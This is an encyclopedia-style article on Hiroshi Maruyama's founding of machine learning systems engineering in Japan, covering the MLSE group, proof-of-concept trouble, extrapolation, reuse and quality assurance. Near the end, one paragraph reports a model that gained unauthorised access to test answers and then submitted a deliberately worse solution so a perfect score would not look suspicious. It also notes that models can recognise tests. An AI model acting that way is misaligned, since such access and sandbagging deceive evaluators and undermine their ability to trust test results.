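# Hiroshi Maruyama and the founding of machine learning systems engineering in Japan

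## From customer projects to a research group, 2016 to spring 2018

Hiroshi Maruyama is a Japanese computer scientist who argued in 2017 and 2018 that software built by machine learning needs its own engineering discipline, much as hand-written software did in the 1960s. He called it machine learning engineering (機械学習工学). He helped found the Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE) with several software engineering researchers. It started in April 2018 as a special interest group of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology (JSSST). MLSE's members share and organise knowledge about how to specify, build, test and run systems that contain machine learning.

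Maruyama joined IBM Japan in 1983, straight after a master's degree at the Tokyo Institute of Technology. According to the biography printed with his keynote *Machine Learning Systems Engineering* (2022), he worked in IBM's research arm for 26 years, on machine translation, handwriting recognition, web services and other subjects, and ran its Tokyo laboratory from 2006 to 2009. After a short time at Canon, he became a professor at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics in 2011. In April 2016 he moved to Preferred Networks, a Tokyo deep learning company, as chief strategy officer, and by December 2017 he was also president of JSSST. He gave up the strategy post in April 2018, the month MLSE began, and stayed with the company as a fellow, according to the University of Tokyo's profile *Hiroshi Maruyama*.

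### Two ways of making software

Machine learning is a family of methods for getting a computer to do a task by giving it examples. *機械学習型システム開発へのパラダイム転換* ("The paradigm shift to machine learning-based system development"), a workshop report from the research strategy centre of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST CRDS), illustrates this with a system that warns an administrator when something goes wrong. A programmer can write a rule that sends a message if the temperature sensor passes 90 degrees. With machine learning, the developer supplies many samples of normal and abnormal readings, and an algorithm works out the boundary between them, which produces a model. The part that sends the message is still ordinary code, so most real products contain both.

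Software engineering, the body of methods for specifying, designing, testing and maintaining software, grew up around the first kind. In the later twentieth century it borrowed heavily from manufacturing. Maruyama's slides *ものづくりとソフトウェア* (2021) ("Manufacturing and software") show the sequence of defining the requirements, making a conceptual design, then a detailed one, and then testing. The aim was to avoid going back a step, because a factory can hardly rework a product it has already shipped.

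Software engineers who met machine learning engineers in these years asked them what their regression tests and invariants were, and the machine learning engineers had no answer. Regression tests have known right answers, and engineers run them again after every change to find out whether it has broken something that used to work. An invariant is a condition that must hold whenever the program runs, for example that the number of items in a warehouse never drops below zero.

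When a developer trains a model further on new data, the correction can alter behaviour anywhere in the model, whereas in a well-divided program it would stay local. A new version may therefore be more accurate on average and still fail on inputs that the old version handled. Regression testing would count each of these failures as a defect, but the average hides them. Fuyuki Ishikawa and Nobukazu Yoshioka, software engineering researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII), described further difficulties in a June 2018 poster, *機械学習システムへのソフトウェア工学の進化* ("The evolution of software engineering toward machine learning systems"). A tester normally writes down the expected output for each input and checks whether the program produces it. For many learned systems nobody can say what the expected output is, and a program with a coding mistake may still produce plausible results. Testers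 also save effort by grouping similar inputs and trying only a few from each group, but this doesn't work when two almost identical inputs can produce different outputs.

Still, some of it was neglect. Shin Nakajima, a software engineering professor at NII, told the same JST workshop that about two years earlier he had asked several specialists how they debugged deep learning programs. Because machine learning was hardly new, he was surprised to learn that they did nothing a software engineer would recognise as checking a program for correctness.

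### Trials that never became products

Customers noticed a different problem, which was that projects stalled at the proof of concept (PoC). A machine learning project usually starts with this trial, which is meant to show that a system could work before the customer commits to building it. The customer would ask for slightly better accuracy after each result, and the product never arrived. Maruyama said at the December 2017 workshop that customers generally ran a PoC and then had trouble getting any further. He linked this to the exploratory nature of the work, which makes it hard to manage customers' expectations.

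Ishikawa explained the mechanism more fully in an interview for NII's magazine, in the issue *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (2018). For a system that calculates taxes or records employee information, the supplier and client can discuss what it is worth, agree on a price and sign a contract. With machine learning, nobody knows how accurate the system will be until it is built, so the client cannot decide what to order in the same way. The supplier can never promise that every answer will be right, so the client can object afterwards that the accuracy is too low, and the work has no clear end point.

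In the Japanese edition of the magazine, *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学* (2018), Ishikawa called the condition "PoC poverty" (PoC貧乏) and said one could see cases of it all over the place. The English edition has the milder statement that too much effort sometimes goes into trials. Ishikawa added that even a successful trial could lead to trouble, because trial data are limited and a system that handles them may not handle real data.

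Neither Maruyama nor Ishikawa gave a figure for the failed trials, so the evidence here is their testimony. But their accounts agree, even though Maruyama was a strategist at a supplier and Ishikawa was an academic who regularly talked to company engineers. A good part of the trouble was arguably commercial. Ishikawa wanted better tools for discussions with clients, and he wanted the people who pay for such systems to accept that none of them is right every time, which no advance in testing would have achieved.

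### The argument from the software crisis

The common diagnosis in Japan was a lack of people. One forecast put the country's coming shortage at 48,000 specialists in AI and data, and the obvious response was to train more. Maruyama thought machine learning first needed better methods, which more people could learn, as had happened with programming. When IBM brought out its System/360 mainframe in the 1960s, he told the JST workshop, people complained that nobody could write software for so powerful a machine. Programming then meant assembly language, a barely readable notation close to the machine's own instructions, and very few people could do it. By his account, software engineering began with this "software crisis" and produced FORTRAN and object-oriented programming, which let many more people learn to program.

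When an audience member pointed out that Maruyama had left open whether more people were needed, he replied that they were, but that it was no use blindly teaching them to operate Chainer, his own company's deep learning toolkit. He said the method had to exist before anyone could teach it. In the same talk, he described how developers chose a model's complexity by simplifying the model or adding data until it performed well on new cases, and he called this an art and not yet engineering. His worry is understandable, because a skill that only a few practitioners have learned through experience is slow to pass on, even with many government-funded courses.

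One detail of the analogy is wrong. IBM released FORTRAN in 1957, seven years before it announced the System/360, so the language cannot have been a response to a crisis that the System/360 set off. This error does not invalidate the argument, but it complicates it a little, because a much easier way of programming was already available when the crisis came and did not prevent it.

In the talk, the crisis is a shortage of programmers. Less than a year later, Maruyama and Takahide Nogayama of IBM Japan wrote an editorial for a journal issue on the new field. *編集にあたって* ("On editing this issue") (Nogayama and Maruyama, 2019) instead describes projects that overran their budgets and deadlines and still did not finish, and a great deal of poor software. It also gives a longer list of methods as the remedy, covering how to work out what customers want, write programs, run projects, check quality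 and maintain the result. This account makes a better case for a discipline, because training might eventually solve a shortage of programmers, but adding more of them will not help much if competent programmers keep delivering late and faulty systems. The endless trials of the 2010s look much more like this second problem than a shortage.

The editorial concludes that machine learning engineers ought to be able to overcome their difficulties as software engineers once overcame theirs. The analogy is weakest here. The earlier engineers were improving work in which people organise what they know and build a program from it by logical steps. Yoshioka pointed out in an essay in the Japanese edition of NII Today that machine learning instead derives its rules from data, and that the accumulated theory of software engineering does not fit it. The history is therefore a reason to look for methods,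 but it gives rather little reason to expect that the search will succeed or that any methods found will resemble the old ones.

In his 2021 slides, Maruyama described software development as having moved away from the manufacturing model since about 2000. Other software teams had already faced for years some of the problems that customers found strange in machine learning projects, such as not knowing at the outset what they would get.

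### From a keynote to a learned society's group

Maruyama first took his concerns to software engineers in 2016, in a keynote on requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that defines what a system should do. He also emailed Mikio Aoyama, a software engineering professor at Nanzan University. In 2017 the Software Engineering Symposium held a panel on the subject, and a meetup titled "Machine learning × software engineering" took place that November.

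The participants' findings went to a software engineering workshop in December. On 8 December Maruyama spoke at the JST workshop, where Fukushima, the agency's organiser, named him as the person calling for "machine learning engineering". Maruyama thanked Fukushima and others for the growing awareness of the problem. Others shared his concern. *Outlook for big data and machine learning* (2017), an article in one of the agency's journals, had listed a new methodology for developing systems from data among four technical challenges for the field.

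The next step was a session at the Information Processing Society of Japan's winter workshop, at Miyajima in January 2018. Ishikawa and Yoshioka from NII, Takeo Imai from the start-up LeapMind, and Maruyama proposed it. Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018) gave *機械学習工学* the English title "Machine Learning Systems Engineering", which the group later took as its name. They invited both machine learning engineers and software engineers, including people who had not yet worked in the area but wanted to.

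They wrote in their abstract that traditional software engineering had had "almost no effect" on systems of this kind, and that engineers were working by trial and error. This was probably too strong. A few weeks earlier, an audience member had asked Maruyama how far the world had got with such problems. He answered that Google was furthest ahead, because its people approached machine learning with the habits of software engineers and had published many papers on it. If he was right, a fair amount of traditional software engineering did carry over, at least at a company that was already strong in it. The abstract is a better description of a typical Japanese development team's situation than of the state of knowledge at the time.

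MLSE began as an official JSSST research group in April 2018, with Ishikawa as its chair. Accounts of the founding sometimes give 2017 instead, as Maruyama does in the abstract of his 2022 keynote, which says "we launched a community" that year. The earlier date fits the informal community, which was meeting by November 2017, before the official group existed. JSSST already had a group on the foundations of software engineering, and its *各研究会の紹介* ("Introduction to the research groups") still lists the two side by side. Imai had taken over as chair of MLSE by the time of that listing.

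The group, MLSE, was a collective effort, as Maruyama said in his 2022 slides. He supplied the name of the discipline and the historical argument for it, and made the case to software engineers from 2016 onwards. He was also president of the society that gave the group its home, which probably helped. Ishikawa was first author of the January proposal and chaired the group, and NII Today credits him with a central role in launching it.

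Ishikawa described the organisers as facilitators who would provide a forum, and he expected most participants to be company engineers and researchers. In September 2018 Yoshioka reported that more than 70 per cent of participants came from companies. This mattered to him because industry had been drifting away from software engineering meetings, and academics working without industry may invent and solve problems that nobody has. At this stage the participants were mostly describing their difficulties to one another and sorting them. Yoshioka admitted that it was not yet clear whether researchers could contribute any solutions.

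More than 500 people came to the opening symposium, which almost certainly took place in May 2018, although Maruyama's 2022 slides date it to March. Ishikawa and Yoshioka's poster for an open house at NII on 22 and 23 June mentions a large symposium in May, with the materials already online. They made the poster within weeks of the event, whereas the slides date from four years later. The group also did not yet exist in March.

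Machine learning researchers also took an interest in the group. Masashi Sugiyama, who directs the AI centre of the national research institute RIKEN, attended one of its meetings that year and told NII Today that he was struck by the enthusiasm there. His centre had about 600 full-time and part-time researchers, few of whom worked on software engineering.

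## Programming by examples: Maruyama's account of machine learning

Maruyama presented machine learning to software engineers as a second way of writing a function, using the conversion of Celsius to Fahrenheit as his example. *Impact of Deep Learning on our Society* (Maruyama, 2018), the slides for a talk that February, begins with the ordinary way. The programmer already knows that F = 1.8C + 32 and writes a single line that multiplies the input by 1.8 and adds 32. For 20 °C, the program returns 68 °F.

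In the other approach, which Maruyama described at the JST CRDS workshop in December 2017, the developer buys a Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit one and reads both from time to time. Each pair of readings is an example of an input with its correct output. An algorithm then searches for a function that reproduces the examples, so nobody needs to know the conversion formula.

The simplest search of this kind fits a straight line, F = aC + b, by finding two numbers, a and b. Maruyama's slide gives the result as F = 1.8C + 32 + e, where e is a random error, centred on zero, that accounts for the scatter of real readings around the line. In his 2021 slides he described finding a and b as the programming itself. The examples and a measure of error replace a written specification, and the method of least squares finds the pair of numbers with the smallest error.

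The developer must, however, choose the straight line beforehand. If the true relation is curved, no straight line will fit it. A formula with many adjustable numbers can follow a curve, but it can also follow the errors in the readings and then predict new readings badly, a problem statisticians call overfitting. Maruyama argued for deep learning because a large, flexible network can often approximate a function without much overfitting, so the developer no longer has to guess the function's shape.

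His demonstration network has one input, two hidden layers of ten nodes each, and one output. A node multiplies each incoming value by a weight, then adds up the results and one more number, the bias. A hidden node then applies a ramp function (ReLU), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The first hidden layer has 10 weights and 10 biases, the second has 100 weights and 10 biases, and the output has 10 weights and one bias, for a total of 141 parameters. Training starts from arbitrary parameter values. Each of many rounds measures the average squared error on the readings, works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts all the parameters slightly.

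### Far outside the readings

Suppose the readings run from 0 to 40 °C and somebody enters 1,000. A network of ramp functions computes a chain of straight segments and continues in a straight line after the last bend. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of such a network, trained in the usual way, quickly become linear outside the range of the data. The network can therefore match only targets that are nearly linear there. In the paper's experiments, networks extrapolated linear targets well.

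Maruyama's example is an easy one because temperature conversion is linear, but small errors still grow outside the data. If the last segment is exactly right at 40 °C but has a slope of 1.77 instead of 1.8, the answer at 1,000 °C is about 1,803 °F instead of 1,832. By contrast, the output of a network built from tanh, an S-shaped function, flattens towards a constant outside the data, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022). Its answer at 1,000 °C could therefore be wrong by well over a thousand degrees.

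Neither network gives a warning, and the hand-written function also gives none when it converts −500 °C, an impossible temperature, into −868 °F. Unlike the networks, though, the function is correct at every temperature that can exist, and its author knows why.

The choice between ramp and tanh also shows that the developer still has to make assumptions about the problem. An anonymous listener raised a similar objection when Maruyama lectured to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) in June 2019. According to the list of questions in JSAI's *Invited talk by Dr. Hiroshi Maruyama* (2019), the listener accepted his complaint about overpromising in AI but asked whether it wasn't also an overpromise to say that deep learning needs no model, since researchers build knowledge into the network's structure and the training method. The objection seems right. Deep learning lets the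 developer assume less about the function, but the remaining assumptions are easier to overlook because they never appear as a formula.

### Where the requirement goes

Maruyama called the first way of building the converter deductive development and the second inductive development. In deductive development, engineers write the requirement first and refine it step by step into a system with separate components for tasks such as recognition, planning and control. In inductive development, training data replace the requirement, and the result is a single network from input to output.

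He added trial-and-error development, his name for reinforcement learning. The system behaves somewhat randomly at first, receives a score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The requirement comes as feedback after the system acts. He illustrates this in his slides with self-driving cars demonstrated at Toyota's booth at the 2016 Consumer Electronics Show.

The slide on inductive development has the equation "Requirements = Training Data Sets", which goes too far. If the Fahrenheit thermometer reads two degrees high, the network will learn the error. Anyone would call the resulting converter wrong, but only because they have a requirement in mind apart from the data. By 2021 Maruyama was more careful, at least about ordinary software, and wrote that a set of tests approximates a specification.

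He also argued that changing a machine learning system costs "virtually zero", which would make such systems suitable for changing and poorly understood environments. Retraining may well take little effort, but it is hard to find out what else has changed, as the engineers who asked about regression tests had noticed.

Vogelsang and Borg (2019) interviewed four data scientists for *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* and concluded that the move from coding to training changes the work of defining requirements. This supports the broader point about requirements, but four interviews are an early indication at best.

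A working product needs two pipelines around the fitted function. The training pipeline extracts raw data, fills in missing values, removes outliers and often includes people who label the correct answers by hand. A learning algorithm then produces the model. The inference pipeline prepares each new input and passes it to the model. Maruyama stressed that both must prepare the data in exactly the same way, which isn't always possible. Suppose the training pipeline divides every temperature by 40 and the inference pipeline does not. The network then processes an input of 20 °C as if it were 800 °C, and the answer is wrong even though the network has no fault. Outliers are harder to treat the same way, because a developer can discard a strange reading during training but a running system has to do something with it.

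Maruyama expected every system to combine inductive and deductive development, and did not want the first to replace the second. He advised using deductive methods where engineers understand the problem well and deep learning where the model is too complex to write down. By this rule, engineers should convert temperatures with the known formula rather than train a network to do it. *Formal Verification and Testing of Machine Learning Based Software* (2020), a Japanese paper, proposes a way to combine the two. Engineers separate the deductive modules from the inductive ones and write a partial specification for the boundary between them. They prove that the deductive part is correct as long as the inductive part meets that specification. They then estimate by testing how likely the inductive part is to meet it, and the proof holds with that probability.

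### Software 2.0

A month before the JST workshop, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, drew much the same distinction in an essay called "Software 2.0", which O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017) listed on 13 November. Boykis (2017) quotes his definitions in *Data ex machina*. Software 1.0 consists of "explicit instructions to the computer written by a programmer", while Software 2.0 consists of the weights of a neural network. In Software 2.0, the developer describes the desired behaviour, for example with a set of inputs and outputs, and uses computing power to search for a program that behaves that way.

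The lecture notes in Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019) explain that the search is feasible because it covers only a continuous part of the space of programs. A small change to a weight makes a small change to the output, so training can improve a network gradually. In ordinary code, by contrast, changing one character may stop the program from running.

Maruyama's slides on deductive and trial-and-error development are dated 22 February 2016, some 21 months before this essay, so he did not take the idea from it. François Chollet and J. J. Allaire's 2018 textbook also draws this contrast, which *Machine learning as programming paradigm* summarises.

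Karpathy made the bolder forecast that many future programmers would spend their time collecting, cleaning and labelling data instead of maintaining complex code. In the abstract of a later talk, Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, he wrote that much of a developer's attention moves from designing algorithms to curating datasets. Maruyama was more interested in the methods these programmers would need.

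By 2021 Maruyama was citing Karpathy and contrasting "programs you make" with "programs you search for". This is arguably a better distinction than deductive versus inductive, because it also covers automatic program repair, in which a computer searches for a version of ordinary code that passes a set of tests.

### How universal is a deep network?

Maruyama called deep learning a universal way of programming. In his 2018 slides, he wrote that a deep network can approximate "ANY high-dimensional function" and is "Pseudo Turing Complete!", and he repeated this in his 2021 slides. A Turing-complete system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory.

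He cited a theorem that the mathematician George Cybenko published in 1989. It concerns networks with a single hidden layer, which compute sums of the form

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ),

where σ is a continuous S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Take any continuous function on a bounded region, and any margin of error above zero. Cybenko proved that some sum of this form stays within that margin everywhere in the region. The result carries over to ramp functions, because subtracting one ramp from another, shifted copy gives a suitable σ.

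The theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but it gives no method for finding them, sets no limit on how many nodes the network might need, and doesn't imply that training on a sample of the function's values will find them. Maruyama knew this, at least in part. At the workshop he restated his claim "more plainly" as meaning that for any function there is some deep network that approximates it. The slides omit this qualification and the conditions that the function be continuous and the region bounded. The bound matters because a large enough network of ramps can closely follow any continuous curve inside the region but can only produce straight lines far outside it.

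"Turing complete" is harder to defend, even with "pseudo" in front, because the same slides define deep learning as a stateless function. Such a network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, whereas a general computer can store results and repeat a step as often as the problem requires. Maruyama was right that one method can serve for an enormous range of tasks, but that does not make it Turing complete.

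### Three limits, and how they have fared

Maruyama told the workshop that statistical machine learning has several essential limits, and described three of them.

One limitation Maruyama described is that machine learning works only if the future follows the same probability distribution as the past. This is slightly too strict. If a developer collects the thermometer readings in winter and uses the converter in summer, the distribution of temperatures changes, but a fitted straight line will still do well because the relation between the scales is the same. Maruyama acknowledged that Masashi Sugiyama was studying ways to relax the condition. Something still has to stay constant, and the developer cannot tell from the old data whether it will. If one thermometer starts to drift, for example, all the earlier readings become misleading.

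He also said that a model is almost powerless in regions where it has no training data. Infinitely many functions agree between 0 and 40 °C and disagree at 1,000 °C, so the readings alone cannot show which is correct. How badly a model does there depends on its design. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the success with linear targets to the ramp network itself being made of linear pieces. Those pieces extend without end, which is also why such networks can produce extremely confident predictions far from any data. The behaviour of other designs is hard to guess. The paper's measurements show a GELU network diverging on both sides, even though GELU itself, a smoothed version of the ramp, flattens on one side and rises on the other. For networks like Maruyama's, this limit therefore still applied in September 2026.

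The limit he considered most important comes from random sampling. A die thrown a hundred times could land on one every time, though the probability is only about 1 in 10⁷⁸. Training data might also be unrepresentative by chance, so no system based on deep learning can in principle be guaranteed to be 100 per cent correct.

This is sound about what anyone can conclude from a sample, but it doesn't follow that nobody can ever guarantee a trained network. The 141-parameter network has a finite number of straight segments, so an engineer could compare the ends of each one with 1.8C + 32 and prove that the error never exceeds, say, half a degree between 0 and 40 °C. But this proof needs the formula, and nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like. Tasks like recognising pedestrians are the reason for using deep learning.

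### Improvising and imitating

Customers sometimes asked for a deep learning system that would respond to emergencies. Maruyama said this was impossible because such systems lacked data from unseen regions. He said the term "artificial intelligence" made people think of flashes of insight and an ability to improvise, which these systems did not have. He made a similar point around the start of 2020 in *人工知能研究者として私たちがすべきこと* ("What we should do as AI researchers"), where he described robots that think for themselves about new situations as science fiction, though only "at present".

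Statistics does not imply any of this. A new situation may be an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar parts, and a model that has learned the parts may cope with it. Maruyama's view was a reasonable judgement about the systems of 2017, most of which did one task each, but it no longer holds. In July 2025 an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students that sets new problems every year, by solving five of the six problems. Such problems usually require some insight because standard procedures seldom solve them. His advice about emergencies remains sounder than his reason for it, since a system that can improvise may still not do so reliably enough for a moving car.

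He made a related claim in October 2024. In *MLSE WG開設申請書* ("Application to open an MLSE working group"), Maruyama (2024) wrote that language models had reached human level in handling language but were basically imitating the past. He argued that finding new knowledge would require better search, or optimisation. The plan for a session at the group's 2025 summer camp repeats this argument.

Maruyama explained the idea behind the application in his paper *動的最適化の挑戦* (2024) ("Challenges of dynamic optimisation"). An ordinary optimisation problem has a domain D, the set of candidates, and an objective u that scores each candidate. Both normally stay fixed, and Maruyama considered the fixed domain a major bottleneck. He proposed studying sequences of problems in which D and u change, and credited Takeo Imai with much of this formulation.

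He explained it using mountain heights. The highest peak in the Kanto region is Nikko-Shirane, at 2,578 metres. If the domain grows to include Tohoku, only the Tohoku mountains need checking, because the heights in Kanto have not changed. Deciding which way to extend the domain is harder. Adding Nagano prefecture to Kanto raises the maximum to 3,190 metres, but adding Shizuoka or Yamanashi brings in Mount Fuji, at 3,776. In science, the equivalent would be a program that proposes a new basic physical quantity when length, time and the other known ones are not enough to express a law.

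The mountain example works because everyone knows where Mount Fuji is. In a real search, one would have to estimate what lies outside the explored region, which is the extrapolation problem again. The paper defines a class of sequences for which one can calculate the best direction, but gives no general way to calculate it when the new territory is unknown.

The description of imitation fits a model trained only to continue existing text. By late 2024 developers were also training language models by reinforcement learning, which Maruyama himself had described as trial-and-error development, and the results since then have made his claim out of date. In May 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs, an automatic test scores them and the best ones go into the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with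 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method since 1969. It also found a better arrangement for the kissing number problem, which is about how many equal spheres can touch a central one of the same size without overlapping. Its arrangement in 11 dimensions has 593 spheres, and the previous best had 592.

AlphaEvolve supports the other half of his argument because it combines a language model with search. But in both cases people had set the goal beforehand, so neither result shows whether a machine can usefully change a problem while solving it, which is what Maruyama wanted to study.

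### The forecast for 2020

In 2018 Maruyama conjectured that more than half of the new software developed in 2020 would have inductively trained components. Nobody seems to have checked whether he was right, and he did not return to the conjecture in his 2021 slides on the same subject.

The share of new software that has machine-learned components depends on what counts as a piece of software. It would be much lower in a sample of all new code repositories, which include countless small scripts, than in a sample of new commercial products. The share also depends on what counts as a component. A shopping app might contain a model that its developers trained, or it might only send speech to another company's recognition service.

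High Scalability's *Machine Learning Driven Programming* quotes Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, as estimating that around 10 per cent of Google's 25,000 developers were proficient in machine learning. This is only a rough guide to how many products used it, since a few specialists can supply a component to many teams. But if the share was that low at Google, it is hard to believe that half of all new software elsewhere had its own trained component soon afterwards. The conjecture was probably false if it meant models trained for the product. It might be true if any call to a trained service counts, but it would then be weak evidence of how many developers needed a new engineering discipline.

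The spread of AI coding tools does not rescue it. When a language model writes the temperature converter, it will most likely produce the same line of code that Maruyama put on his slide. Training produced the tool, but the finished program contains no trained component, and a programmer can read it, test it and correct one part without disturbing the rest. A product that calls a language model each time it runs would belong in Maruyama's count, but hardly any such software existed in 2020. Karpathy now calls programming these models in English "Software 3.0", with the prompt as the source code (Trencseni, 2025, *Karpathy*).

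## Reuse, quality and requirements: the agenda of December 2017 and the objections to it

At the workshop of 8 December 2017, Maruyama named three themes for machine learning engineering: reusing what earlier projects had produced, assuring quality, and stating requirements. According to the JST CRDS report, other participants questioned in the general discussion how much of this was new. In his slides of February 2018, Maruyama rearranged the agenda under requirements, testing, tools and operation. He presented it mostly as questions, such as how to translate requirements into training data and how to notice that the world no longer matches them.

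### Reuse

Maruyama called the history of software engineering a history of reuse. Programmers seldom write their own sorting routine, because they can call one that someone else wrote and tested. He described four ways to reuse a trained model.

Two of them require the model itself. A developer can copy it, as with any other program, or fine-tune it by training it further on a small amount of data from a related task. For example, a model that finds scratches on one factory's parts might learn to find them on another factory's parts with far fewer new examples than a fresh model would need.

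The other two need only the model's answers. In an ensemble, the developer averages the answers of several models for the same task. Maruyama said that theory shows the average to perform better than the individual models, which is true only in a limited sense. For squared error, with models f₁ to fₙ, their average f̄ and the correct answer y,

(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)².

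Suppose two temperature converters give 66 and 71 °F for 20 °C, which is actually 68 °F. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, or 6.5 on average. An ensemble that averages their outputs gives 68.5, with a squared error of only 0.25. The ensemble's squared error is never higher than the average of its members' squared errors, and it is lower whenever they disagree. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member. If the converters give 68 and 72, it gives 70, even though the first converter was right. Majority voting lacks even this limited guarantee. If three models are each right 40 per cent of the time, independently, on yes-or-no questions, their majority is right only about 35 per cent of the time.

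In distillation, a developer sends many inputs to somebody else's model, records the outputs, and trains a new model on these pairs. The new model performs much like the original, but its parameters are entirely different. Maruyama said there was no consensus on whether to call this copying. Tani, who headed NEC's security research laboratory, asked how a supplier could charge for something that is an imitation but not a copy, and suspected that the supplier might never find out about it. Fujiyoshi, a robotics professor at Chubu University, suggested hiding a watermark in the network to reveal unauthorised fine-tuning. A watermark in the parameters would probably not help against distillation, because distillation does not copy them.

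There was still no consensus in 2026, and by then governments had joined the dispute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It also calls distillation a "widely used and legitimate training method", so the complaint is about access and purpose. *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) likewise says legality depends on how the developer got access to the original model and on the contracts and statutes that limit that access. According to Guan, copyright offers a weak claim in the United States because a model's weights and outputs usually don't count as original works. Guan's slides list contract and trade secret law as alternatives.

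American officials have not made the principle any clearer. On 8 September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). A week earlier, the Department of Justice had argued in court that training on copyrighted text is fair use. Klaassen (2026) objects in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that Washington cannot hold both positions. Perhaps it can, if the wrong lies in the false accounts and broken terms of service. In that case, the answer to Maruyama's question is that distillation itself is not copying.

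### Why one change reaches everything

Customers always asked Maruyama about quality assurance, and developers of embedded systems tended to lose interest once they heard that nobody could promise 100 per cent. He cited one difficulty from a paper by Google engineers, who called it CACE ("Changing Anything Changes Everything"). Every step of the training and inference pipelines affects the final accuracy, so a team cannot test the steps one by one and then trust the whole.

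Even a straight line fitted to three thermometer readings shows the effect. Correct readings at 0, 20 and 40 °C are 32, 68 and 104 °F, and least squares gives F = 1.8C + 32. If somebody misreads the last one as 110, the fitted line becomes F = 1.95C + 31. The converter is now five degrees too high at 40 °C, where the mistake was, but also two degrees too high at 20 °C and one degree too low at 0 °C. If a programmer mistyped one entry in a conversion table, only that entry would be wrong.

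Developers can also misjudge a finished model. They usually train it on one part of their data and check the result on another, called the validation set, then adjust the settings and try again, often many times. Maruyama pointed out that the validation set has by then become part of the learning. Suppose a developer tries 100 models that each guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. The best will probably get about 62 right, and the developer may conclude that it has learned something, although it will score about 50 on new questions.

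His remedy was to set some data aside before the work begins and never let the developers see it. He thought "validation set" was a bad name for the data used in tuning, because software engineers would call that check "verification" and keep the word "validation" for the final one. He added that deep learning researchers were often careless about this.

### Judging the product

Maruyama said that people respond with "I told you so" when a deep learning system causes an accident. He asked whether software was any safer under the V-model, the conventional process in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then back up through matching levels of tests. He cited a website's average of about 0.4 defects found after release per 1,000 lines of code, and said the figure was similar for safety-critical systems. At that rate, users would later find about 40 defects in a program of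 100,000 lines.

The comparison shows that conventional software isn't perfect either, but it doesn't support his suggestion that the two kinds are about equally reliable, because defects per line and wrong answers per input are different quantities. A faulty line may never run, or it may run every second. Such a line is also usually easier to correct than a wrong answer from a learned system.

His next argument, about quality, was better. Companies mostly vouch for software by its process quality, for example by counting development reviews. This is indirect evidence, because a team can hold many reviews and still write a bad program. Maruyama proposed measuring product quality instead. An independent body would keep a test set hidden from developers and run each finished model on it. He compared this with Japan's public crash-test programme, which can test only sample cars, whereas testing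 one copy of a program covers every copy.

He exaggerated the contrast with conventional software. As Nakajima explained in the next talk, conventional software engineers also run the product and compare its output with known answers. Machine learning makes it easier to make a statistical statement about the product, because its developers already think of inputs as samples. Suppose the independent body tries 10,000 independent cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. The body can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.03 per cent.

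That limit may be excellent for sorting parcels, but for a car that classifies the scene once a second, it could still mean an error about every 56 minutes. The body would need about three million error-free cases to bring the limit down to one in a million. The cases must also be independent, so 10,000 frames from one afternoon's drive would not qualify, and the system's actual use must resemble the test.

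Language models have since made it more important to keep test sets secret, and harder to do so. They learn from text collected from the web, which often includes published test questions and their answers. A model trained on these may score well from memory, a problem known as test contamination. A hidden test set avoids this at first, but a tester who sends the questions to a model on the developer's servers has given them to the developer. To prevent that, the tester would have to run the model elsewhere or keep writing new questions. A supplier who can resubmit a model until it passes would also slowly turn the secret set into another validation set.

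Some models can now recognise that a task is a test and choose their answer accordingly, a difficulty that Maruyama did not have to consider. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) show this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They also cite a case documented by Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An independent body would therefore have to protect its answers from the model as well as from the developer, and even then the model might behave differently in use than in the test.

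### The postal-code objection

Akira Maeda, who oversaw part of a JST funding programme, did not see what was new about machine learning, and in the JST CRDS discussion he asked several times what it changed. Machines had been reading handwritten postal codes for years. Everybody knew that they made mistakes, and suppliers delivered them with a stated accuracy, such as 99.9 per cent on a benchmark.

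Nakajima answered that a programmer can give an ordinary function a precondition, for example that the input lie between 1 and 10. The precondition works as a contract in which the caller promises to supply only such inputs, and the program can reject any others. He doubted that anyone could write a comparable condition for the data sets used in machine learning, because their distributions rarely follow a simple formula. Maeda replied that a character recogniser programmed by hand, which might measure where the ink is concentrated, has the same problem, because nobody can list all the ways of writing a seven.

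Fukushima, the organiser, had once developed postal readers. He thought that postal staff were satisfied because huge numbers of real letters pass through the machine every day, so they see how it handles both ordinary and strange handwriting. He said that a benchmark shows which algorithm is better, but not how well it will work at a customer's site, where the lighting, for example, may be different.

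Maruyama then conceded that machine learning's quality problem was an old one, and said it would be enough for customers to understand that they were buying something like a postal-code reader. Maeda suggested that wider uses and higher demands might still require a new idea of quality. Maruyama replied that the old idea would be enough if customers accepted it.

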